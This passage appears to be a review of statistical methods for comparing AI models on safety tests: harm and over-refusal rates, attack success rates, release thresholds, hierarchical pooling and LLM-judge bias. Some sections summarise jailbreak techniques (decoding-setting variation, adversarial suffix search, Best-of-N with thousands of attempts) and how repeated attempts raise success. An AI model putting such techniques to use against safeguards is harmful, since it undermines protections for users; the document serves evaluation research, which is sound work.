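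A tolerance removes models that stay on the list only because of a trivial advantage. With a tolerance of half a point, Mistral-7B's lead of 0.13 points on refusals would count as a tie, and the evaluator would drop it in favor of Qwen-2.5-32B even without setting a limit on harm. An evaluator can also keep one representative of each group of similar models. Auer and colleagues studied a version of this that aims for a small set covering the frontier. Using the release gate's tolerances, the company has already shown that B is an acceptable substitute for A on every metric, so it can drop A even though it can't show that B dominates A.

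Customers who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on a range. B overtakes C once harm is weighted one and a third times as heavily as over-refusal, so if every customer would weight harm at least twice as heavily, nobody needs C. Allouah and Duchi's theory allows for such restricted ranges, and the number of prompts needed depends on how many models could each be the clear best under some weighting in the range.

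Even an unrestricted range of weights can exclude some models that no other model dominates. For example, a model D might have a harm rate of 4%, an over-refusal rate of 7% and an attack success rate of 9%. Neither B nor C dominates it, but for any weights, at least one of them has an expected loss no higher than D's. Narrowing the range requires the customers to agree on which weights to rule out, and the hospital's drug-information desk might well object to counting a harmful answer as twice as bad as a refusal.

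## Weighing the metrics and minimising expected loss

The company in the example needs weights that suit its one assistant, not weights that a hospital and a tutoring service would both accept. It must run A, B or C. Keeping A is also a choice with an expected loss, because A too gives harmful responses and refuses harmless requests. On the decision-theoretic view, the company should put a number on how bad each kind of failure is, use the test results to calculate each model's expected loss, and run the model with the lowest, even if its lead isn't statistically significant.

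*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who can take either of two buses to a railway station. The statistician estimates from past journeys that the downtown bus arrives in time for the train on 70% of trips and the crosstown bus on 67%, with a p-value of 0.6 for the difference. The statistician should still take the downtown bus, because the alternative to choosing the bus with the higher estimate is to toss a coin.

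Vickers and colleagues also showed how demanding statistical significance could lead to unnecessary medical procedures. Their hypothetical prediction model for prostate cancer, with results from 600 patients, would spare about 9 in every 100 men a biopsy. But its advantage over giving everyone a biopsy has a p-value of 0.058, and a study would need four or five times as many patients to have reasonable power. Doctors who waited for a significant result would carry on with the unnecessary biopsies in the meantime. Vickers and colleagues still see a role for significance tests at an earlier stage, since a drug should enter a decision analysis only after trials have shown that it works.

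The economist Charles Manski goes further, arguing in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019) that statistical decision theory should replace hypothesis tests for choosing treatments. He points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that the theory of testing does not justify the customary 5% false-positive rate or 80% to 90% power, and does not account for how much patients lose when a test is wrong.

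### Expected losses for A, B and C

The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the company believes about each true rate before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate. After rescaling, the product is the posterior, which describes what the company should believe after the test. A loss function then states how costly it is to run a model with given true rates. The simplest one is a weighted sum, so that

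expected loss = w_H × (harm rate) + w_R × (over-refusal rate) + w_I × (attack success rate),

where each rate is the mean of its posterior. With a flat prior, that mean is close to the measured rate (2.2% instead of 2.0% for B's harm rate), so the table uses the measured rates.

| Weights on harm, over-refusal and attacks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 29 | 22 | 28 |
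| 1, 2, 1 | 33 | 26 | 22 |

B and C tie if all failures count equally. B wins if harm counts three times as much as the others, and C wins if over-refusal counts twice as much. In general, B has a lower expected loss than C when

2w_H + 8w_R + 8w_I < 5w_H + 4w_R + 9w_I, which simplifies to 3w_H + w_I > 4w_R.

A never wins, because B dominates it on the measured rates.

With the triple weight on harm, B leads C by 6 points. The standard error of that lead is √((3 × 1.3)² + 2.1² + 2.3²), or about 5 points, so the probability that B is better than C is about 0.89, and the probability that it is the best of the three is about 0.84. A significance test comparing B with C would be inconclusive. If the standard errors were twice as large, the probability that B is better than C would fall to 0.73, but the company should still choose B. The expected losses would still be 22 and 28, because the loss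 is a weighted sum and its expected value depends only on the mean of each posterior.

The weights have to reflect how common each kind of prompt is as well as how bad each failure is, because the three rates come from different kinds of prompts. Suppose users send the assistant ten times as many harmless requests on sensitive topics as harmful ones. Weights of 3 and 1 on the two rates then make one harmful response count as much as 30 needless refusals. A company that thinks a harmful response is only three times as bad as a refusal should give the harm rate a weight of 0.3, and it would then choose C.

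### A release threshold from the costs of two mistakes

Kaur applies the same reasoning to a simpler decision, in which a model is either unsafe or acceptable and the developer either releases it or waits. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe.

1. The expected cost of releasing is the posterior probability that the model is unsafe times the cost of a wrong release. The expected cost of waiting is the posterior probability that it is acceptable times the cost of a needless delay.
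2. Releasing is therefore at least as cheap as waiting when the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are 1/L or lower.
3. The posterior odds equal O × Λ, where Λ is the probability of the test results for an unsafe model divided by their probability for an acceptable one.
4. The developer should therefore release the model if Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

If a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds, the threshold is 0.01. The results must then be at least 100 times as probable if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. For rare harms, this can take many thousands of prompts without a single failure.

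Suppose the company treats a harm rate of 4% as unsafe and 2% as acceptable, and ignores the rates in between. B's eight harmful responses in 400 are about 13 times as probable at 2% as at 4%, so Λ is 0.08. With even prior odds, this justifies releasing B if releasing an unsafe system is 10 times as bad as holding back a safe one, but not if it is 100 times as bad. If earlier evidence had put the chance that B is unsafe at only 10%, the threshold for the 100-to-1 case would rise to 0.09, and the result would justify release there too. The same eight responses can therefore justify releasing B or holding it back, depending on the prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors, neither of which the test measures. A developer who adopts the conventional 5% error rate is making an implicit assumption about both, usually without working out what it is.

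### Partial pooling of noisy scores

Scores near a release threshold are hard to interpret. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether a developer with a danger threshold of 25% on a capability test should treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Their software, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculates a posterior distribution for the true rate. The developer can use this distribution to find the probability that the true rate is above the threshold.

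HiBayES uses a hierarchical model, which represents the levels in test data: repeated answers belong to a prompt, prompts belong to a topic, and topics belong to a broader domain. An evaluator could estimate each topic separately, which gives very noisy results for small topics, or merge them all, which hides real differences. The hierarchical model assumes that the true rates of the topics come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution along with the rates. The effect is called partial pooling. In a simplified version,

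pooled estimate = k × (topic's own rate) + (1 − k) × (overall rate), with k = V / (V + S),

where V is the variance of the true rates across topics and S is the sampling variance of the topic's own rate.

Suppose 20 of the 400 harm prompts are about fraud and B gave a harmful response to two of them, a rate of 10% compared with 2% overall. If true rates typically differ between topics by about 2 points, V is 4, S is about 10 and k is 0.29, so the pooled estimate for fraud is 4.3%. If the 10% had come from 400 fraud prompts, k would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 9.1%.

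Hierarchical models help most when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES partly for tests with fewer than 20 results each, because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical models gave the most stable results. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related results. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray analysed tests of resistance to attacks with a hierarchical model that groups similar prompts, and report that it reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

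Safety evaluators should be especially careful with pooling because it can hide a serious risk. If B really does respond harmfully to 10% of fraud prompts, the partially pooled estimate is less than half the true rate, and that rate is the most important number in the test. The company should also look at the unpooled rate and probably buy more fraud prompts. The statistical model also has to include every important source of variation. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple sampling error predicts, especially for agents. If the model leaves out this extra variation, the posterior is too narrow and a probability such as 0.89 is too high.

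Pooling doesn't determine the weights either. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, so a plain average over all the questions mostly reflects reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain scores. That midpoint is the right summary for a user who cares equally about both domains, but a user who only writes code would want the coding score.

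### Differences too small to matter

A posterior can also support the conclusion that two models are about equally good. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, define a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter. For classifier accuracy, they use one percentage point either way. They then calculate the probability that the first model is better by more than that, the probability that the second is, and the probability that the two are practically equivalent.

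With the same region for harm, B has a 50% probability of being better than A by more than a point, a 46% probability of being equivalent, and a 4% probability of being worse by more than a point. B has a 94% probability of beating C by more than a point.

To turn these probabilities into a verdict, Benavoli and colleagues assign a loss of 20 to a wrong verdict and 1 to giving no verdict. A verdict is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 95% probability of being right, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. By that rule, the company can't give a verdict on either pair. But those losses suit someone who is writing up results and can leave the question open. The company has to run some model the next day, so giving no verdict means keeping A or paying for more tests, and each option has its own loss.

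They tried the method on 540 comparisons between classifiers. The standard test found no significant difference in 341 of them, and for 74 of those, the method gave a probability above 95% that the two classifiers were practically equivalent. Of the 199 comparisons with a significant difference, the method classed six as practically equivalent and left 51 undecided.

The analyst chooses the width of the region, and *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) accepts that no limits are uniquely correct. One percentage point seems far too wide for harm, because it is half of B's measured rate. Under HiBayES's equivalence rule, which needs no such region, two models are equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with small samples, because testing a model on 20 prompts may produce an interval wide enough to contain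 almost any other model's.

### When more testing is worth its cost

Vickers and colleagues think uncertainty should guide further research rather than the immediate choice. In their example, the statistician takes the downtown bus and records how long it takes. They also warn that people often call for more research to put off a decision, as happened with curbs on tobacco and pollution.

Health economists estimate whether more data would be worth buying. The expected value of perfect information combines the probability that the current choice is wrong with the loss if it is, and *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* treats it as an upper limit on what anyone should pay for more evidence. Real studies give imperfect information, so *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* also defines the expected value of sample information, the average improvement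 in the decision from a study of a given design and size. The analyst simulates the results the study might produce, finds the best choice after each one, and compares the average outcome with that of the current choice. The study is worth running if the expected improvement is worth more than the study costs.

For the company, which gives harm three times the weight of the other metrics, perfect information would reduce the expected loss by about 0.4 points. If each point costs the company $100,000 over the life of the model, it should spend no more than about $40,000 on further tests. Repeating the whole evaluation, with 2,850 new responses from the three models, would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.08 points, or $8,000, so it would be worthwhile only if each response cost less than about $3 to produce and judge. The company could do better by spending mainly on harm prompts,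 since the harm rates account for about 60% of the variance in B's lead over C.

If all the metrics had equal weight, B and C would tie, and learning which was better would be worth about five times as much as it is when harm has triple weight. Data are most valuable when the options are close and a mistake would cause a large loss, and a p-value measures neither of these.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calculates a break-even price for extra evidence in materials science. Choices based on benchmark results alone were wrong about a material's band gap, an electronic property, for 20.3% of candidates. Measuring every candidate that the benchmark left ambiguous was cheaper than relying on the benchmark alone if one measurement cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. On a set of toxicity data, the break-even price was only 1.2% of that cost.

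### Rare but severe failures

Two models with the same expected loss can have very different worst cases. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares whole distributions of outcomes, using a method from finance called stochastic dominance. One model has first-order dominance over another if its outcome is at least as good at every percentile, and anyone who prefers better outcomes should choose it. A model has second-order dominance if its average is at least as good over the worst 1% of outcomes, the worst 2% and so on up to 100%, and anyone who is averse to risk should choose it.

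Neither kind of dominance adds anything to the company's table, because each result there is either a failure or a success, and the model with the lower failure rate always dominates on that metric. To learn more from dominance, the company would need its judge to grade severity. Suppose the judge gives all 20 of C's harmful responses a severity of 2, and gives seven of B's eight a 2 and the other a 20. B then has the lower average severity over the 400 prompts, 0.085 compared with 0.1. But B's worst four responses average 6.5 and C's average 2, so neither model dominates. A company that fears one disaster more than many small failures might choose C.

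Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics into a single score for each output, which they call a metrics portfolio, and compared models on 5,000 prompts. Because exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample, they measured how far each pair of models departed from it and ranked the models by average departure. Google's Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last when the ranking took account of its worst outputs.

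The method still requires someone to decide how the metrics combine into one score. A simpler option is to keep the expected loss and assign a separate weight to each grade of severity. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives formulas for the posterior mean and interval of any such weighted score. Rare severe failures will usually be the least certain part of the score, because a few hundred prompts may produce only one or none.

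### Disputed weights and priors

If the metrics measure different things, a single total depends heavily on the exchange rate between them, such as how many needless refusals equal one harmful answer. Many people would object that no one has the authority to set that rate. Decision theorists reply that anyone who chooses between B and C accepts some rate, whether or not they write it down. For example, someone who picks C while caring equally about attacks and over-refusal has in effect given harm no more weight than over-refusal.

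The company can at least check whether the dispute affects its choice by finding the tipping point, the value of an input at which the best option changes. Medical analysts often do this. Vickers and colleagues cite a study of steroids for pregnant women with a respiratory infection. The estimated risk of intensive care on steroids was 22%, and it would have to reach 32% before withholding steroids became the better choice. In the example, with the other two weights at 1, the tipping point between B and C is a harm weight of 1, so B is the best choice at any harm weight above 1.

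If the range includes the tipping point, the company could use the minimax-regret rule, which Manski recommends when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best option, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For weights on harm from 0.5 to 5, that is B, whose largest regret is 1.5 points, compared with 9 for A and 12 for C. The result depends on the ends of the range, so people who can't agree on a weight may also disagree about where the range should start and end.

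Priors can matter almost as much as weights. Suppose the company has seen harm rates of about 3% in similar models and counts that experience as 200 extra prompts. Its estimated harm rates move to 2.3% for B and 4.3% for C, B's lead in expected loss falls from 6 points to 3, and the probability that B is better than C falls from 0.89 to 0.75. The tipping point for the harm weight rises from 1 to 1.5. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), priors should have more influence with 100 to 1,000 samples per category than with several thousand, and the company's tests are at the low end of that 100 to 1,000 range.

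Luettgau and colleagues answer that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that evaluators can check it by simulating scores from it and seeing whether they look plausible. They recommend mildly informative priors that the data can easily overturn. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics tool for AI evaluations, avoids the argument by using methods without priors, although it acknowledges that one of its recommendations is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. Running the analysis with two or three reasonable priors would show the company whether the choice between B and C depends on the prior.

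A harder problem arises when developers choose the metric weights used to judge their own models. A developer loses most from a delayed release, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad one, so the cost ratio it chooses will tend to be too low. It could also look at the results first and then decide that over-refusal deserves double weight, which would make C the winner. Manski describes the general practice of choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion as conflating science and advocacy, and cites the economist Paul Samuelson's view that analysts should work out the consequences of value judgments and leave society to make them.

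Kaur asks developers to publish the cost ratio and prior odds behind each threshold, to register their decision criteria before the decision, and to let independent bodies assess the design of the test. Publishing results for a range of weights also makes it harder to choose a convenient weight. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for an AI system that advises whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal sequence of offers. The study reports results for seven ratios between the costs of the system's two possible errors, fixed in advance and ranging from 0.1 to 9. As the ratio rises, the probability required to keep a kidney in sequence falls from 91% to 10%. A reader who disagrees with the main ratio of 0.5 can look up the results for another.

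Some failures may be so serious that no number of avoided refusals would make up for them. The company can then set minimum standards, like those used to shrink a Pareto frontier, and choose the model with the lowest expected loss among those that meet them. The 4% limit on harm would exclude C, however much weight the company gave to over-refusal.

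## Fixing the measurements before comparing models

The 4% limit on harm, like every other rule so far, takes the measured rates as given. But if the company had worded its judge's instructions slightly differently, B might have had 18 harmful responses instead of 8, and the limit would have excluded B as well. Some researchers think such problems often matter more than sampling error. Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but a judge that misreads one model's style will misread it just as often in a longer test. On this view, the company should find out what its three rates measure before it argues about tolerances or weights.

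### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose medical researchers compared the share of patients alive two years after starting a new treatment with the share alive three years after starting the old one. The comparison would be unfair however large the samples were, because the two figures measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same fault.

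They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the evaluator should first define by writing down a threat model with three parts. The success criterion is the rule for which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution is the set of harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one. The conditions are everything else, such as what the attacker knows and the system's settings. The judge only approximates the success criterion, and the list of test prompts only approximates the goal distribution.

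Comparing two rates requires two things that a confidence interval does not help establish: the quantities behind the rates must be comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and the test must measure those quantities accurately, which they call measurement validity.

Test prompts can easily fail the second requirement. One well-known study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) used 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them worked without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they thought only one clearly did. A model that answers such questions gets a worse safety score for behaviour that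 would improve its score on the company's over-refusal test.

### One attempt or many

Their main example of incomparable quantities involves two jailbreak methods. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to pick its words, and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the researchers generated one response to each harmful request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success.

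If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The number of attempts alone might explain the gap between 89% and 31%.

To separate the two explanations, Chouldechova and colleagues had two Llama 2 models generate 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, however, rose with temperature. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them had at least a small chance, and a small chance per attempt can make at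 least one success in 49 attempts likely.

They also tried the 160 prompts from the other study on Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, asking each one 50 times at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who reports a best-of-many success rate should first show that the method beats repeating the plain prompt.

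The company's evaluators tried each attack once, and B's attack success rate was 8% while C's was 9%. Suppose every attack has an 8% chance of working on B each time, while on C the same 9% of attacks always work and the rest never do. An attacker who tries each attack ten times would succeed with 57% of them on B and 9% on C. The company can't tell from single attempts whether B and C actually differ in this way.

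*V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, deals with this by reporting the attack success rate as a function of the number of runs. The evaluators run each task four times. If the attack works in k of the four runs, the chance of at least one success in n runs drawn from those four is

1 − C(4 − k, n) / C(4, n),

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs from a. An attack that worked once in four runs counts as 25% for one run, 50% for two and 100% for four. Four clean runs don't prove that an agent is safe, since an attack with a 20% chance of working would fail four times in a row 41% of the time.

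### Random seeds and temperature

Ordinary harmful requests can also get different answers when they are repeated. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 of them to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

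| Share of requests whose label changed between seeds | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, so labels should not change, but small rounding differences in the hardware can alter the text. The judge also caused some of the changes. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The "partial" label adds to the instability. With only two labels, the average share of requests whose labels changed falls from 25% to 18% if partial compliance counts as harmful, and to 11% if it counts as safe.

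Larsen then asked how many responses an evaluator needs to find the label a request usually gets. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends collecting one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the test mixes temperatures.

That advice suits an evaluator who wants to classify each request. The company wants an overall rate, and changes in opposite directions mostly cancel in an average. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged benchmark altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the total score by about a point. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed from run to run, and the changes almost cancelled, although one summary measure still moved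 by as much as 0.06.

The company's standard errors already account for this randomness. With one response per prompt, the formula p(1 − p)/n covers both the choice of prompts and the variation in the model's answers, so unstable answers do not add further error to the harm rate. Repeating old prompts reduces only the variation in answers, so for coding tests *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of two or three runs and then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

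Instability matters much more when users can ask again. Among the requests that ever got full compliance in Larsen's tests, the median expected number of tries before the first success was two. Temperature is also a test condition, like the others in the threat model. A company that tests at temperature 0 and deploys at 1.0 measures a different system from the one its users get, no matter how many prompts it uses. Testing at temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a repeatable score either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores for AI agents varied about as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures, and sometimes more.

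### Rewording the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that sampling error can be the smaller problem. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way. Six called for a separate assessment of each claim in a response, and six called for one overall verdict. In each group of six, three gave the judge an expert persona and three used neutral language, and the versions within each set of three differed only in wording.

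| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

At a harm rate of 25%, a test of 400 prompts has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Changing the judge's prompt moved DeepSeek's measured harm rate by 24 points, even though its responses stayed the same. Rewording the prompt while keeping its structure and persona fixed accounted for up to 20 of those points. One of the stricter versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a more lenient one used "senior AI safety evaluator".

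The order of the models changed much less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.89 across pairs of instruction sets. With six models, that means roughly one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DeepSeek was the least safe model and MiniMax the safest under all 12 sets of instructions. Most of the reversals were among models in the middle, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

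A buyer choosing between two middling models would still have a problem. Suppose the incumbent were Claude Sonnet 4.6, the candidate GLM-5 and the tolerance 1.5 points, as in the example. GLM-5's measured harm rate is more than 1.5 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's under all six sets of instructions for assessing claims separately, so it fails even the point-estimate rule, but it passes under all six for giving an overall verdict. The evaluator may have chosen between the two formats for convenience.

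Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions are best. The instability was also concentrated in copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their harm rate changed by 39.6 points, and no other category's changed by more than 5.4. Reasonable people disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song does any harm, and an evaluator could probably remove most of the variation by stating a rule for such cases or reporting copyright separately.

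Judges agree much more often when they have something definite to check. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' answers on 22 cybersecurity tasks with a second judge, which agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts and produced almost the same ranking. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of whether models recognise physical risks, judges compare each response with a reference answer. Replacing the judge moved no score by more than 1.5 points and reordered only models that were already within two points of each other. The company's attack test probably resembles these two, if its judge only has to check whether the model followed the hidden instruction, but the harm test is closer to HarmBench.

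### Responses that are neither harmful nor safe

Some judges can also label a response "ambiguous", which usually earns half a point. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) recalculated the rankings of 26 small language models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, with ambiguous responses counted as harmful, counted as safe, given a quarter or three quarters of a point, or left out.

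On HarmBench, where the judge labeled 55% of responses ambiguous, the average model's rank varied by 7.4 places out of 16. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, only 6% of responses were ambiguous and the average variation was 0.75 places. Changing the judge from GPT-4o to a Llama model reduced the average variation on HarmBench to 4.5 places. The two judges gave opposite verdicts on only 4% of HarmBench responses, but on another 21%, one gave a clear verdict and the other chose "ambiguous".

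Many of the ambiguous responses were irrelevant or incoherent, so a small model can get half credit for safety because it failed to understand the request. Shaik and colleagues found that the "ambiguous" label was more common when the model's text was less fluent and less related to the prompt. They recommend reporting the share of ambiguous responses separately. The problem is smaller for larger models, which received far fewer of these labels on AirBench, another of the benchmarks. For A, B and C, it would be enough to publish the harm rates twice, with ambiguous responses counted once as safe and once as harmful.

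### When judge errors cancel

A common defence of imperfect judges is that every model faces the same one, so its errors should cancel in a comparison. Whether they do follows from a short calculation. Let θ be a model's true harm rate, d the share of harmful responses that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = dθ + f(1 − θ).

If d and f are the same for A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

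measured difference = (d − f) × true difference.

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, its errors shrink the measured difference but can't reverse it, provided the judge is better than chance. Suppose the true rates of harmful responses are 3% for A and 2% for B, and the judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured rates are then 3.7% and 2.8%, and the difference falls from 1.0 to 0.9 percentage points.

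Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of B's harmless responses, perhaps because B explains its refusals at length and mentions the dangerous material. B's measured rate rises to 3.8%, and B looks slightly worse than A. When harm is rare, nearly all responses are harmless, so a one-point difference in the false-alarm rate adds almost one point to the measured difference between the models.

This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the systems are equally safe.

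Real judges do treat models differently. Earlier researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one type of safe response for a harmful one when it came from Claude 2.1, but rarely when it came from other models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of responses could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. A judge's errors can also be mostly of one kind. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked a judge's verdicts on agents with long-term memory and found that it had wrongly flagged 112 responses and missed only two violations.

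*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses to five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. One judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. These figures exaggerate how often the judges would be wrong in an ordinary test, because people labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of a typical test.

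*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more convincing on attacks that make many attempts. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps a response that a judge labels harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In the paper's highlighted example, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of any attack and the lowest after correction for false alarms. Voting among several judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%.

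### Correcting a judge with human labels

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, solving the first equation for θ removes the bias:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and estimates d and f from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. The interval for the corrected rate also has to allow for the uncertainty in d and f. When d is close to f, the formula divides by a number near zero, so the corrected rate becomes very unstable.

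Estimating d and f once and using them for every model can distort the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example. It compares how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions, so the true difference was known. The results below are for biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
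|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The judge was far better at assessing Qwen's answers, with d − f at 0.38 against 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a reason not to share the correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly equal and the warning signs were mild, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

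The last method in the table, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on the labelled ones).

The weight λ is close to zero when the judge's verdicts are poor predictors of the human ones, so a poor judge does less damage than in the formula above. Each model needs its own labelled sample. This approach was the most reliable in Fiedler's comparisons, but in biology it overstated Gemma's lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

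*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the work behind the evalstats software, finds that high agreement between a judge and people doesn't make the judge's raw verdicts safe to use, although evaluators often justify using them this way. In its simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. A plausible explanation is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement did reduce the risk, but a strongly biased judge with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.81 could still produce false positives 37% of the time.

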